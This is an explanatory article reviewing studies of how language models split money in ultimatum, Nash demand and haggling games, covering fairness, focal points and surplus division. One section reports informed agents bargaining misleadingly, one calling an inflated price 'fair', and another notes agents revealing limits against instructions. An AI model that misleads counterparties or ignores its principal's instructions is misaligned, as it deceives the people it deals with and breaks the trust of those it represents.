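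Bad advice to people leads to even larger losses. DeepSeek advises a person facing an AI to offer 10 per cent at every stake. Yet when DeepSeek plays the AI responder to a human proposer, its estimated minimum is 27 per cent at $10 and still 13 per cent at $10,000. It would refuse every offer it recommends, so its estimated loss in this condition is 100 per cent. GPT-5 mini's loss here is 96 per cent, but that probably comes from tiny amounts, since its average minimum is a little under 1 per cent and an offer of one cent out of $10 therefore counts as refused.

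The estimates for human responders assume that people accept offers of at least 25 per cent. GPT-5 mini's loss then rises from 8 to 60 per cent, because many of its offers fall below that threshold. GPT-5 mini, which comes closest to textbook self-interest, therefore does well against a copy of itself but badly against people, where offering half would have earned it more.

### What happens when a second player really takes part?

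Experimenters have had models play the ultimatum game with each other since at least 2024. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) compares the standard game with a version that has one extra turn. In the longer version, the first player makes an offer, the second makes a counter-offer, and the first then accepts or refuses. The opening offer no longer matters, because the second player has become the real proposer. GPT-4, now an old model, played the standard game as theory recommends but did not fully adapt to the extra turn. Its reasoning also sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. Both facts suggest that it partly relied on having read about the standard game. Responders sometimes accepted large sums immediately, even when the split was unfair. People also tend to become more willing to accept an unfair split as the amount offered to them grows.

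A much larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games, including the ultimatum game and the Nash demand game. Sixteen of the models, most of them cheaper versions, played each other and copies of themselves, with five trials for every pairing. Nine more powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, played only against simple scripted opponents, with one trial each. Most games lasted ten rounds against the same opponent, and both sides could see the full history of play.

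The models in this study had an opponent to bargain with, unlike those in Araujo and Uhlig. But the instructions that Affonso prints describe the opponent only as "another player", so a model that offers half may well be treating that opponent as a person.

Anthropic's models offered between 40 and 50 per cent in the ultimatum game, which is about what people offer. OpenAI's newest models offered less, though Affonso gives no figure for them. This fits the low offers that Araujo and Uhlig found for GPT-5 mini. Offers therefore depend a good deal on the developer, and language models as a group have no typical offer. The figures are averages, so they don't show whether half was the most common offer or whether the models usually offered 45 per cent.

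In the Nash demand game, the 16 models that played each other demanded, on average, between 32 and 51 per cent of the total. Anthropic's models averaged 32 to 41 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

Demands this low waste money. Suppose two agents each demand 36 out of 100. The demands fit within the total, so each agent gets 36 and the remaining 28 go to nobody. Both principals end up with 14 less than they would from an equal split. If both agents demand 41, 18 go unclaimed, and if both demand 32, 36 go unclaimed. If one agent demands 36 and the other 50, only 14 go unclaimed, but the principal whose agent demanded 36 bears the whole loss.

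A low demand can still make sense for an agent that doesn't know what it is up against. A demand of 36 succeeds as long as the other side asks for no more than 64, while a demand of 50 fails against anything above 50. Suppose the opponent never asks for more than 64 but asks for more than 50 with probability p. Demanding 50 then earns

50(1 − p)

on average, and demanding 36 earns 36 for certain. The lower demand is better if p is greater than 0.28. An agent with that much reason to fear a greedy opponent is right to be cautious, but two cautious agents facing each other throw away more than a quarter of the money. In Schelling's version of this game, 36 of 40 people avoided the problem by claiming exactly half.

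So Anthropic's models seem to act like humans in the ultimatum game and less so here. This is odd if they are following one convention of equal division, because a player who expects the other to claim half should also claim half. But the comparison is limited in two ways. Four of Anthropic's six models played only scripted opponents, and a model facing a script that claims 60 does best by claiming 40. Those four are also the more capable models, so the only Anthropic models that bargained with other models were the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's cheaper model.

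The average is also hard to interpret. An agent that demanded 50 in half of the rounds and 22 in the rest would average 36 without ever demanding 36. Half the sum would then be one of its two usual demands, which would lead to a quite different conclusion. How demands change between rounds matters too, since players who can see that 28 points went unclaimed last time have an obvious reason to ask for more.

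The low demands don't seem to be part of a general willingness to cooperate. Affonso also ran the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, and nine other cooperation games. Across these games, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained with each other. In the text they produced while deciding, Anthropic's models used the word "fairness" two to three times as often as other developers' models. But models could mention fairness whether they demanded 36 or 50, so the word count is weak evidence about which rule they were following.

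Affonso paired models with copies of themselves and with other models, but compares the two pairings only for cooperation, so the results don't show whether models divide differently with copies. Most models cooperated at least as much with a copy as with other models. The 38 games included the dictator game, but Affonso doesn't report how much models gave in it.

### Can an instruction to be greedy remove the equal split?

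If models strongly favour equal division, they should tend to return to it even when told to do something else. Researchers have tested this by giving models personas, short descriptions of a character to play. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) question how robust the results of such studies are in the dictator game, and propose varying neutral prompts to measure what a model does by default. Persona experiments still show how far an instruction can change a model's behaviour, which matters to a principal who wants a tough negotiator.

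Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, made proposers and responders greedy, fair or selfless and had them divide $10. The responder could refuse an offer and wait for another one, for up to five rounds. If they still hadn't agreed, both got nothing. Responders therefore lost nothing by refusing in the early rounds, unlike in the ordinary ultimatum game. The main experiment consisted of 2,700 games with six older models, including GPT-4o and the same 70-billion-parameter Llama that Araujo and Uhlig used.

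When both agents had the fair persona, they always reached a deal and nearly always split the money equally in the first round. This is weak evidence of a convention, because the prompt defined a fair person as someone willing to share equally. The greedy proposers are more informative, because they ended up with only 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, even though they described their opening strategy as greedy in 896 of 899 cases. Yadav and colleagues had expected a greedy person to get at least 70 per cent. They suspect that training on human preferences limits how selfishly a model can behave, but they did not test a model without that training.

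In an October 2026 revision, Yadav and colleagues added a smaller test of four newer models, with ten games in each condition. Their results table shows that a greedy Claude Opus 4.8 always opened by asking for at least $7, the standard for greed, although they write that it proposed 50–50 whenever the responder was fair or greedy. The responder kept refusing, and the two sides settled in the fifth round or just before it, at $5 each on average. With fair responders, all 20 deals were exactly equal.

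The refused offers averaged about $2.50 for the responder. This is consistent with Opus first asking for $9 and then coming down by a dollar each round, although other sequences would give the same average. When the responder was selfless, it accepted at once, and Opus kept about $9 out of $10.

The instruction stopped the equal split from being the opening offer, but bargaining still ended there. This is most striking in the 20 games between two greedy copies, because neither had been told to care about fairness. A responder who only wanted money would have accepted $1 in the last round, yet the proposer raised its offer to half. This resembles Schelling's account of open bargaining, in which concessions stop at half.

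There are other explanations. The persona prompt defined all three characters before assigning one, so even the greedy agents had just read that fair people share equally. The printed prompts mention a maximum number of rounds without giving the number, so the agents may not have known that the fifth round was the last. And an agent that started at $9 and conceded a dollar a round would reach $5 in the fifth round even if half had no special appeal.

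Two of the other new models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like Opus. Their greedy proposers also made greedy opening offers and ended within a few percentage points of half against fair or greedy responders. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, got its principal a larger share in this test than the three more capable models did. Without a prompt to reason first, its greedy proposers kept 74 per cent against fair responders. Against greedy responders, they kept more than 80 per cent of the money in the deals they made, though two games in ten ended with nothing for either side.

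## Do models settle on the same focal points as people and as each other?

Two agents that can't talk may still make matching choices. They may both know which option stands out to people and choose it because each expects the other to, which is how Schelling's focal points work. Or they may be built so similarly that they answer most questions the same way, whether or not they are trying to match. For example, two copies of one model could both claim $50 out of $100 because they are copies.

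Experiments can distinguish these explanations. Knowing what stands out to people should help a model coordinate with people, and with other developers' models if they know it too. Being built alike should help most when a model faces a copy of itself, and make coordination harder when two agents need to do different things.

### How often do models match?

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, gave people in Amsterdam and Nottingham short lists of options. One Nottingham list was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Depending on the instruction, people picked any option they liked, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to choose the same option as a partner. Aharon and colleagues put the same 28 questions to more than 20 models. They asked each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. When the task was to guess or match a partner's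 choice, they told the model that its partner was another language model.

They measured success with the coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten people answer the question about places, and six choose Florida, two Nevada, one Colorado and one Ontario. Counting each pair in both orders, there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs who both chose Florida and 2 × 1 = 2 who both chose Nevada, out of 10 × 9 = 90. The index is 32/90, or about 0.36. Multiplying it by the number of options, here five, gives a normalised index of about 1.8. On this scale random choices score about 1, and complete agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

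People who were trying to match averaged 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Three Llama models, compared only with one another, scored 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.50 on the Nottingham ones. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. When Aharon and colleagues pooled these five models with two from OpenAI, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones.

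Most of the models' agreement was already present when they picked freely. On the Nottingham questions, people who picked freely scored 1.20, barely above chance, and trying to match added almost a full point. The Llama models scored 2.21 when they picked freely and gained only 0.29 from trying to match, and the Qwen models gained 0.15. This suggests that the models matched mainly because they were alike, and only a little because they reasoned about a partner.

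### What stands out to a model?

Models often settled on answers that few people would choose. On the question about places, most people trying to match chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option listed. That strategy fails if the partner sees the list in a different order. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people overwhelmingly matched on money, while the models most often chose chocolate.

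Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by what might make them stand out. An answer could be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the largest or smallest, or central, meaning that the options are symmetric around it. On the Nottingham questions, people's choices fell into most of these groups, while the choices of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B were concentrated on central options. This suggests that models may favor midpoints, but the analysis covers only this model, and its choices were spread much more evenly on the Amsterdam questions.

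Thinking for longer didn't help GPT-oss coordinate, and the higher of its three reasoning settings (low, medium and high) sometimes made it worse. The model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option. It isn't obvious that reasoning should help, because economists don't agree on how people solve these problems. One of the two experiments by Bardsley and colleagues supported cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players rely on shared beliefs about what others would be drawn to before reasoning. The other supported team reasoning, in which players ask what would be best for them as a pair.

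Aharon and colleagues also mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's. The mixed group's normalised index was 0.54 lower than that of people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The second figure puts the Nottingham mixture at about 1.31. If half of the answers came from people, then a quarter of random pairs are two people, a quarter are two answers from the model, and half are one of each. Suppose the model's answers matched each other only as often as chance, for a score of 1. The score x for a person paired with the model then satisfies

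¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × 1 + ½x = 1.31,

which gives an x of about 1.03. If the model agreed with itself more often than that, x would be lower still. So on the Nottingham questions, a person and the model matched about as often as chance at best.

This may understate the model's knowledge of people, since the prompt had described its partner as another language model. Another version of the prompt said that the model and its human partner were from the same city, either Nottingham or Amsterdam, and instructed the model to choose what a person from there would like. The loss from mixing then shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. Models also matched one another more often, with the Qwen models rising from 1.92 to 2.80 on the Amsterdam questions. On a question about times of the week, where models had been split between two answers, nearly all now chose Saturday night, as most people do.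 Models evidently have some knowledge of human focal points that they don't use unless the prompt calls for it.

Models sometimes apply too much knowledge when choosing a focal point. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from a list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

### Do models match because they are built alike?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) distinguish how similar models' answers are by default from how models adjust that similarity when rewarded for it. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. The questions listed no options, so respondents could not follow a rule such as "choose the first one". One group only had to give a valid answer, another was rewarded for matching a partner's answer, and a third was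 rewarded for giving a different answer from a partner's. The models, which include Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier.

The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, in per cent.

| Players | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
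| Two different models | 36 | 52 | 8 |

The reward for matching raised agreement by 17 percentage points among people, 14 among copies of the same model and 16 among different models. Models therefore match more often than people largely because they already agree more without the reward. The table probably understates how much models respond to the reward, because Ballestero and colleagues told the models to think thoroughly only when matching or differing mattered. When the models received that instruction in the unrewarded task too, agreement in that task fell to 45 per cent for copies and 26 per cent for different models.

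Different models still matched more often than people did, which is some reason to expect two developers' agents to settle on the same focal point, though it may not be the one people would choose. When matching paid, 47 per cent of people named Ford as a car maker, while 98 per cent of the models' answers were Toyota. The published frequencies imply that a person and a model would match on this question about 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two people and 96 per cent for two models. The most common city was New York among people and Paris among models. The most common month was November among people, who took the survey that month, and January among models. Both groups favoured blue as a colour and roses as a flower.

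The models had much more trouble when they were rewarded for differing. This should be the easier task, since two players choosing at random from n options match on average only once in n tries. In their written reasoning, the models usually concluded correctly that they should name something obscure, but they often chose the same obscure thing. When asked for a geometric shape, they answered "pentagon" a fifth of the time. Ballestero and colleagues then asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Copies of the same model now matched 12 per cent of the time and different models 3 per cent, so the models were capable of doing better. Google's Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the rewards. Its copies agreed 92 per cent of the time with no reward, 92 per cent when rewarded for matching and 93 per cent when rewarded for differing.

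Information about the partner made little difference. Telling models they faced an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2 points when differing was rewarded. Telling them they faced another person had even smaller effects. This counts against any explanation in which models match by working out what a particular partner will expect.

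Models' difficulty in choosing differently from each other matters for dividing money, because any unequal split in the Nash demand game requires two different claims. Similarity between models therefore favours an equal split, whatever they have learned about fairness. This effect should be weaker between models from different developers, which made the same choice much less often when they were rewarded for choosing differently.

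### What happens when the agents want different things?

Naming a city involves no conflict, because both players gain from any match. People find focal points harder to use when their interests conflict, according to earlier experiments cited in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019). But *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) found that cues unrelated to money can still guide people who divide things without talking.

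One such cue is distance. In the Bargaining Table game, a 9 × 9 board has a blue square for one player, an orange square for the other and several disks worth different numbers of points. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to one of the two squares. If they assign a disk to the same square, that square's owner gets the disk's points. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of the disk's value. People usually assign each disk to the nearer square.

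On one of the boards, the five disks are worth 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The players could agree on any of 32 assignments, and each is a Nash equilibrium because a player who deviates turns the agreement into a penalty. Six of these assignments give each player 6 points, so a player who wants an equal split still has to work out which six-point share the other expects them to take. Closeness singles out one of the six, in which blue gets two of the 3-point disks and orange gets the other three disks.

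Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, had 93 students play ten boards each. They designed the boards so that two players who always followed closeness would each score 52 points in total. They then had simple programs play against the students' recorded choices. A "cooperative" program always followed closeness, and a "greedy" one claimed every disk. Aharon and colleagues later did the same with language models. The table shows average points over the ten boards when people played orange.

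| Blue player | Points for blue | Points for orange |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 28 |
| GPT-oss | 29 | 32 |
| Cooperative program | 32 | 34 |
| Greedy program | 37 | −11 |

GPT-oss and the people it faced both earned more than the average person in the same role. Aharon and colleagues conclude that it behaves much like the cooperative program. A principal who cared only about points would have preferred the greedy program, which earned 8 more. But two greedy programs facing each other would each lose about 21 points, while two that followed closeness would each gain 52. Following the convention therefore earns less than greed against people, who often give way, but is valuable against another machine that follows it too. Only one model took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often two models would agree.

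Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff had almost no effect. Its average fell from 28.5 points to 27.3, and its human opponents' average fell from 32.0 to 31.5. Model size mattered more. With no extra instruction, GPT-oss-20B earned about as much as the larger model, but the people it faced averaged only 18.8 points. Longer reasoning again didn't consistently raise scores.

The nearly equal scores are not evidence that the model was trying to divide equally, because closeness also gives both sides the same total over the ten boards. On eight of those boards, closeness favours one side, so splitting each board equally would mean departing from it. Aharon and colleagues report points and disputed disks, but not which disks the model gave away, so it isn't clear which rule the model followed. People don't always follow closeness. In Isoni and Sugden's *Novel evidence of team reasoning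 in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), players were more likely to claim near disks than far ones, but some players favoured by the layout seem to have declined the advantage.

### Do similar models divide a dollar more successfully?

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 models from eight families in all 276 possible ways, including with copies of themselves. Each pair played five rounds of the Nash demand game to divide a dollar, and both models were prompted to maximise their own money. After each round, each model received the other's demand and the reasoning behind it.

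Potter and colleagues also measured how similar the models in each pair were internally. They ran the same texts through both models, recorded the patterns of numbers inside each one, and checked whether texts that produced similar patterns in one model also did so in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pairs scored between 0.11 and 0.92.

Pairs of more similar models earned more. Using Wikipedia passages to measure similarity, Potter and colleagues estimate that each player's total would rise by about 30 per cent as similarity went from 0 to 1. With three other sets of texts, the estimates were between 14 and 16 per cent. Agents from different developers would therefore probably waste somewhat more money than two copies of the same model, but models from the same developer are not always similar. Models from the same family tended to be more alike, yet the least similar pair was two Gemma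 models, both from Google.

Similar models might simply make similar demands. Potter and colleagues controlled for the gap between the two demands and found that internal similarity still predicted earnings, while the gap did not. This doesn't rule out a shared habit of asking for half, because the models earn money only if their demands total a dollar or less, and the gap doesn't measure that. The gap is zero when both models ask for 50 cents and divide the whole dollar, but it is also zero when both ask for 60 cents and get nothing.

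Total earnings don't show how a pair divided the money either, because a pair that splits every dollar 70–30 earns as much as one that splits every dollar equally. Potter and colleagues don't report how often both sides asked for half. In one game they print, Microsoft's Phi-3 medium opened by asking for 40 cents, to leave room for the other side, while a small Gemma model asked for 50, so ten cents went to neither. Phi-3 then raised its demand to 45, but Gemma raised its own to 75, and both got nothing.

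The models could see each other's reasoning, so similar models might also do better because they interpret each other's explanations more accurately. Across the study's cooperation games, similarity in the early layers, where a model starts to process the text, predicted success best. Potter and colleagues take this as a sign that a shared understanding of word meanings matters. But they compared existing models and didn't change any model's internal similarity, so something else that similar models share, such as overlapping training data, could explain the result.

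### Is half attractive because it is fair or because it is central?

When two agents divide $100, a model could choose $50 because it is the equal share, the middle of the range of possible claims or a round number. In another of Potter and colleagues' games, two players each choose a number from 0 to 100 and score more the closer they are to two-thirds of the average. Fairness can't explain a choice of 50 here, because there is nothing to divide. In an example they print, one Llama model opened with 50 and gave as its reason that 50 is "roughly in the middle of the range". This was a poor choice, because a player does best by choosing half of the other player's number, and 50 is half only if the other player chooses 100.

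Not every model chooses the middle. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B always chose 0 in that game, which is the Nash equilibrium. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded models for naming the same positive number, 79 per cent of the answers were 1. Positive numbers have a smallest member but no middle, so models seem to choose whichever answer stands out in a given question. When the question is how to divide money, the midpoint is one of the most obvious answers.

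People sometimes favour equality over position. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), players who could negotiate tended to agree on deals that wasted nothing and were as equal as possible, though the layout sometimes favoured a different division. None of the studies of models described here tests whether models choose the equal share or the midpoint of the allowed range when the two differ. A simple test would let each agent claim any amount from $0 to $80 out of $100, so that the midpoint is $40 but an equal share is $50. Two agents that both chose the midpoint would leave $20 unclaimed.

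The Llama example and Aharon and colleagues' finding about central options are weak evidence, but they make position at least as plausible an explanation as fairness. If models choose the middle because of its position, a principal could change the division by changing the range in the prompt. The models might also keep choosing the middle when it no longer gives each side half.

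## What price do models settle on when they haggle?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes two Claude agents haggling over a broken folding bicycle. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the buyer's agent accepted $65 when the seller's agent suggested that they "split the difference". The deal was part of a December 2025 experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. No human intervened once trading began. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

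The agents used the language of human haggling, though somewhat loosely. The buyer's agent called its $55 offer a way to "meet in the middle", though it hadn't made a lower offer first.

Whether $65 also split the surplus equally depends on the two sides' reservation prices, which the exchange doesn't reveal. The buyer's agent said it had up to $100 for the right bicycle. If the buyer would have paid that much, $65 was an equal split only if the seller's minimum was $30. But every agent received a $100 budget, which may have been far more than the buyer would pay for a ten-year-old bicycle in need of repair.

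The price halfway between two offers can divide the surplus unequally, depending on how extreme each offer is. Suppose a seller's cost is $40 and a buyer's limit is $100, so the surplus is $60 and a price of $70 would split it equally. If the seller opens at $120 and the buyer at $60, the halfway price is $90, which gives the seller $50 of the surplus and the buyer $10.

To see where the difference comes from, call the seller's offer a, the buyer's offer b, the seller's cost c and the buyer's limit v. The halfway price exceeds the equal-surplus price by

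(a + b)/2 − (c + v)/2 = [(a − v) − (c − b)]/2.

Here a − v is how far the seller's offer is above the most the buyer would pay, and c − b is how far the buyer's offer is below the least the seller would accept. In the example these are 20 and −20, so the halfway price is $20 too high. If the buyer had opened at $20 instead of $60, both differences would be 20 and the halfway price would be exactly $70. Splitting the difference therefore divides the surplus equally only when the two sides make equally extreme offers. It also rewards exaggeration, since each extra $20 on the seller's offer adds $10 to the price, as long as the buyer would still pay that price.

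When researchers set the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum, they can measure how the agents divide the surplus. In these experiments, models often settle near an equal split when both agents have the same information and similar ability. But some models reach prices that favour the buyer or the seller, even when bargaining with a copy of themselves.

### How near do they come to an equal split?

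Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, measured the division with what they call the normalised price bias. For a price p, it is

NPB = (p − c)/(v − c) − 1/2.

The fraction is the seller's share of the surplus. The bias is zero at an equal split, 1/2 when the seller gets everything and −1/2 when the buyer does. The $90 price in the example has a bias of 5/6 − 1/2, or 1/3.

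Deng and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a long-outdated Google model, take turns making offers. When neither agent knew the other's limit, the average price was about 8.7 per cent of the surplus away from the equal-surplus price. That gives one side about 59 per cent of the surplus and the other 41. The agents came this close to an equal split even though their prompts described them as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational".

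The agents didn't arrive at their prices just by halving the distance between offers. In one conversation, the seller's cost was $1,000 and the buyer's limit was $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500, and the buyer offered $1,000. Halfway would have been $1,250, which was more than the buyer could pay, so the agents kept making offers.

In a second set of experiments, both agents knew both limits. As the seller's cost changed, the seller's share stayed roughly constant. Deng and colleagues take this as matching the theory of alternating offers, in which shares depend only on patience. But agents that followed a convention of fixed shares would produce the same pattern. Prompts that made an agent impatient changed the price, which wouldn't happen under a simple rule of half each. However, the impatient agent's prompt also included an instruction to close quickly even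 at a slightly worse price, so the agent may only have been following that instruction.

For a human comparison, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an earlier experiment in which people negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000, the seller would accept no less than $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. The median price was $230,000, which splits the $10,000 between their limits equally, whether people could talk or only exchange numbers.

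Four small OpenAI models then played the same negotiation against copies of themselves, 100 times each. When they could talk, the median price was $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano, which gave the seller 35 per cent of the surplus, and $226,300 for o4-mini, which gave the seller 13 per cent. The median was $225,000 for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, which gave the seller none of the surplus. The prices were almost the same when the models could exchange only numbers.

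Shah and colleagues also fitted a curve to each side's offers to see how that side conceded. At their fastest, the model sellers conceded about as quickly as human sellers, but the model buyers conceded only about half to three quarters as quickly as human buyers. The model buyers hardly raised their offers as the sellers lowered theirs. Some of the sellers also revealed their minimum price early, against instructions.

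Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but none of the four models was a top model even in 2025. The human result is also unclear, because people who didn't know each other's limits couldn't calculate the equal-surplus price. They may have settled on $230,000 because it is a round number, or because it is halfway between the asking price and a bid of $220,000.

### Are the models aiming for half?

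Agents can settle near the middle on average without aiming for it. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against a copy of itself. The seller's cost was a random number between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit was a random number between 60 and 80. Sellers with quite different costs often opened at 50, and the final price was usually close to the opening offer, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

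The equal-surplus price in these games also averages 50, so a pair that always traded at 50 would seem to divide the surplus equally on average, however unevenly it split any one game. At that price, the seller would get three quarters of the surplus if its cost were 20 and the buyer's limit 60, but a quarter if they were 40 and 80. The correlation between the seller's opening offer and the final price suggests that these models were not simply finding the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. It doesn't prove that the opening offer caused the final price, because the sellers chose their own openings.

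In another experiment that supports this, Ríos and colleagues varied the surplus from 10 to 90, again in self-play. Claude's sellers did better than its buyers when the surplus was below about 50 and worse when it was above that. For Gemini, the change came at about 65. Agents that aimed for an equal split would show no such reversal. The pattern would make sense if sellers added a modest mark-up to their own cost without realising how much the buyer was willing to pay.

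### Which side do different models favour?

In the largest controlled comparison, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Both agents know from the prompt how much each side's payoff shrinks with every round of delay.

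The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, in per cent, when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Developer | Most capable model | Middle model | Least capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38 | GPT-5 mini: 42 | GPT-4o mini: 40 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 54 | Gemini 3 Flash: 51 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91 | Qwen3-32B: 67 | Qwen2.5-14B: 53 |

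Five of the nine averages are within ten points of half, but Qwen3-Max's sellers gave nearly everything to its buyers. More capable models didn't settle closer to half, and among the Qwen models, the more capable ones split less equally. Persuasion isn't the main cause of these differences between developers, because the three developers ranked in the same order when agents could exchange only numbers. For GPT-5 mini, removing conversation moved the buyer's share closer to half, from 42 per cent to 51.

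Even the averages near half include unequal deals, because Liang and Xu varied how patient each side was. When buyers lost much more from delay than sellers, they got 40 per cent of the surplus, while the theoretical prediction was about 13. When sellers lost much more, buyers got 71 per cent, while the prediction was about 91. The buyers' share moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to half.

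This is the strongest sign in the study of a pull towards equal division, but the model's splits may simply have depended little on patience. They would then be roughly the same in every condition, and if they happened to be near half, they would look like a preference for equality. Qwen3-Max fits this explanation better. Its buyers averaged 91 per cent of the surplus over four patience conditions, and a buyer can get at most 100 per cent in a deal where neither side makes a loss. So even in the condition where theory gave the buyer 13 per cent, its buyers must have received at least 66 per cent, which is more than the 50 per cent that a pull towards equal division would predict.

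Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the division. Their statistical model explains only about 15 per cent of the total variation, and patience accounts for 90 per cent of that explained share. The statistical model doesn't include the developer, so some of the remaining variation presumably reflects the differences in the table.

### What happens when one side knows more?

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, varied what each agent knew about the other's price limit. The agents traded cheap groceries and household goods such as rice, salt and soap. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained with copies of themselves for up to six rounds. Both agents named a price at the same time in each round. Once the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the price halfway between the two.

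The rules therefore automatically split the difference between the bid and the ask, but this doesn't guarantee an equal division of the surplus. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.20 and the buyer's is $3.00, so a price of $2.10 would give each the same surplus. If the buyer bids $2.70 and the seller asks $2.60, they trade at $2.65 and the seller gets about four fifths of the surplus. The rule halves only the ten-cent gap between the offers, and the agents decide where in the range those offers meet.

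When each agent knew the other's limit as well as its own, buyers got between 50 and 56 per cent of the surplus. GPT-5.5 divided it almost exactly equally. In this experiment, equal information and equal ability led to nearly equal shares with models from three developers.

When only one agent knew both limits, the other agent got the larger share of the surplus. Uninformed buyers got 58 to 70 per cent, and uninformed sellers got 62 to 68 per cent. Economic theory predicts the opposite, because an informed agent knows how far it can push the other.

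The opening offers help explain this. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of the trials, while informed agents opened less aggressively and conceded more. If a seller will accept no less than $2.00 for a bag of rice and a buyer will pay up to $2.60, the equal-surplus price is $2.30. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is somewhere between $1.20 and $2.10 might open at $1.60. If the informed seller opens at $2.60 and the two then concede equally, they meet at $2.10. The seller gets just 10 cents of the 60-cent surplus because the buyer's ignorance led it to open as low as a tough bargainer would.

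Informed agents tried to use what they knew by being misleading, but this didn't win them a better deal. Another model rated their honesty only a little above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price", so a model may talk about fairness while trying to get more than half.

When neither agent knew the other's limit, the two Claude models and GPT-5.2 again came close to an equal split on average, while GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen model gave the seller 56 and 60 per cent respectively. But here, too, agents could produce an equal average by always trading at one convenient price. For rice, the seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so both sides could always accept $2.10. Trading at that price every time would give each side half on average, but the seller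 would get 90 per cent if its limit were $1.20 and the buyer's were $2.20.

### What happens when one agent is more capable?

In two of Project Deal's four runs, each employee was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Haiku represented the bicycle's owner, it sold the bicycle to the same buyer for $38 instead of $65. The owner's and buyer's price limits presumably hadn't changed, so at most one of these prices can have split the surplus equally.

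Across items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would almost cancel out. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good deals. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so they didn't seem to notice the difference.

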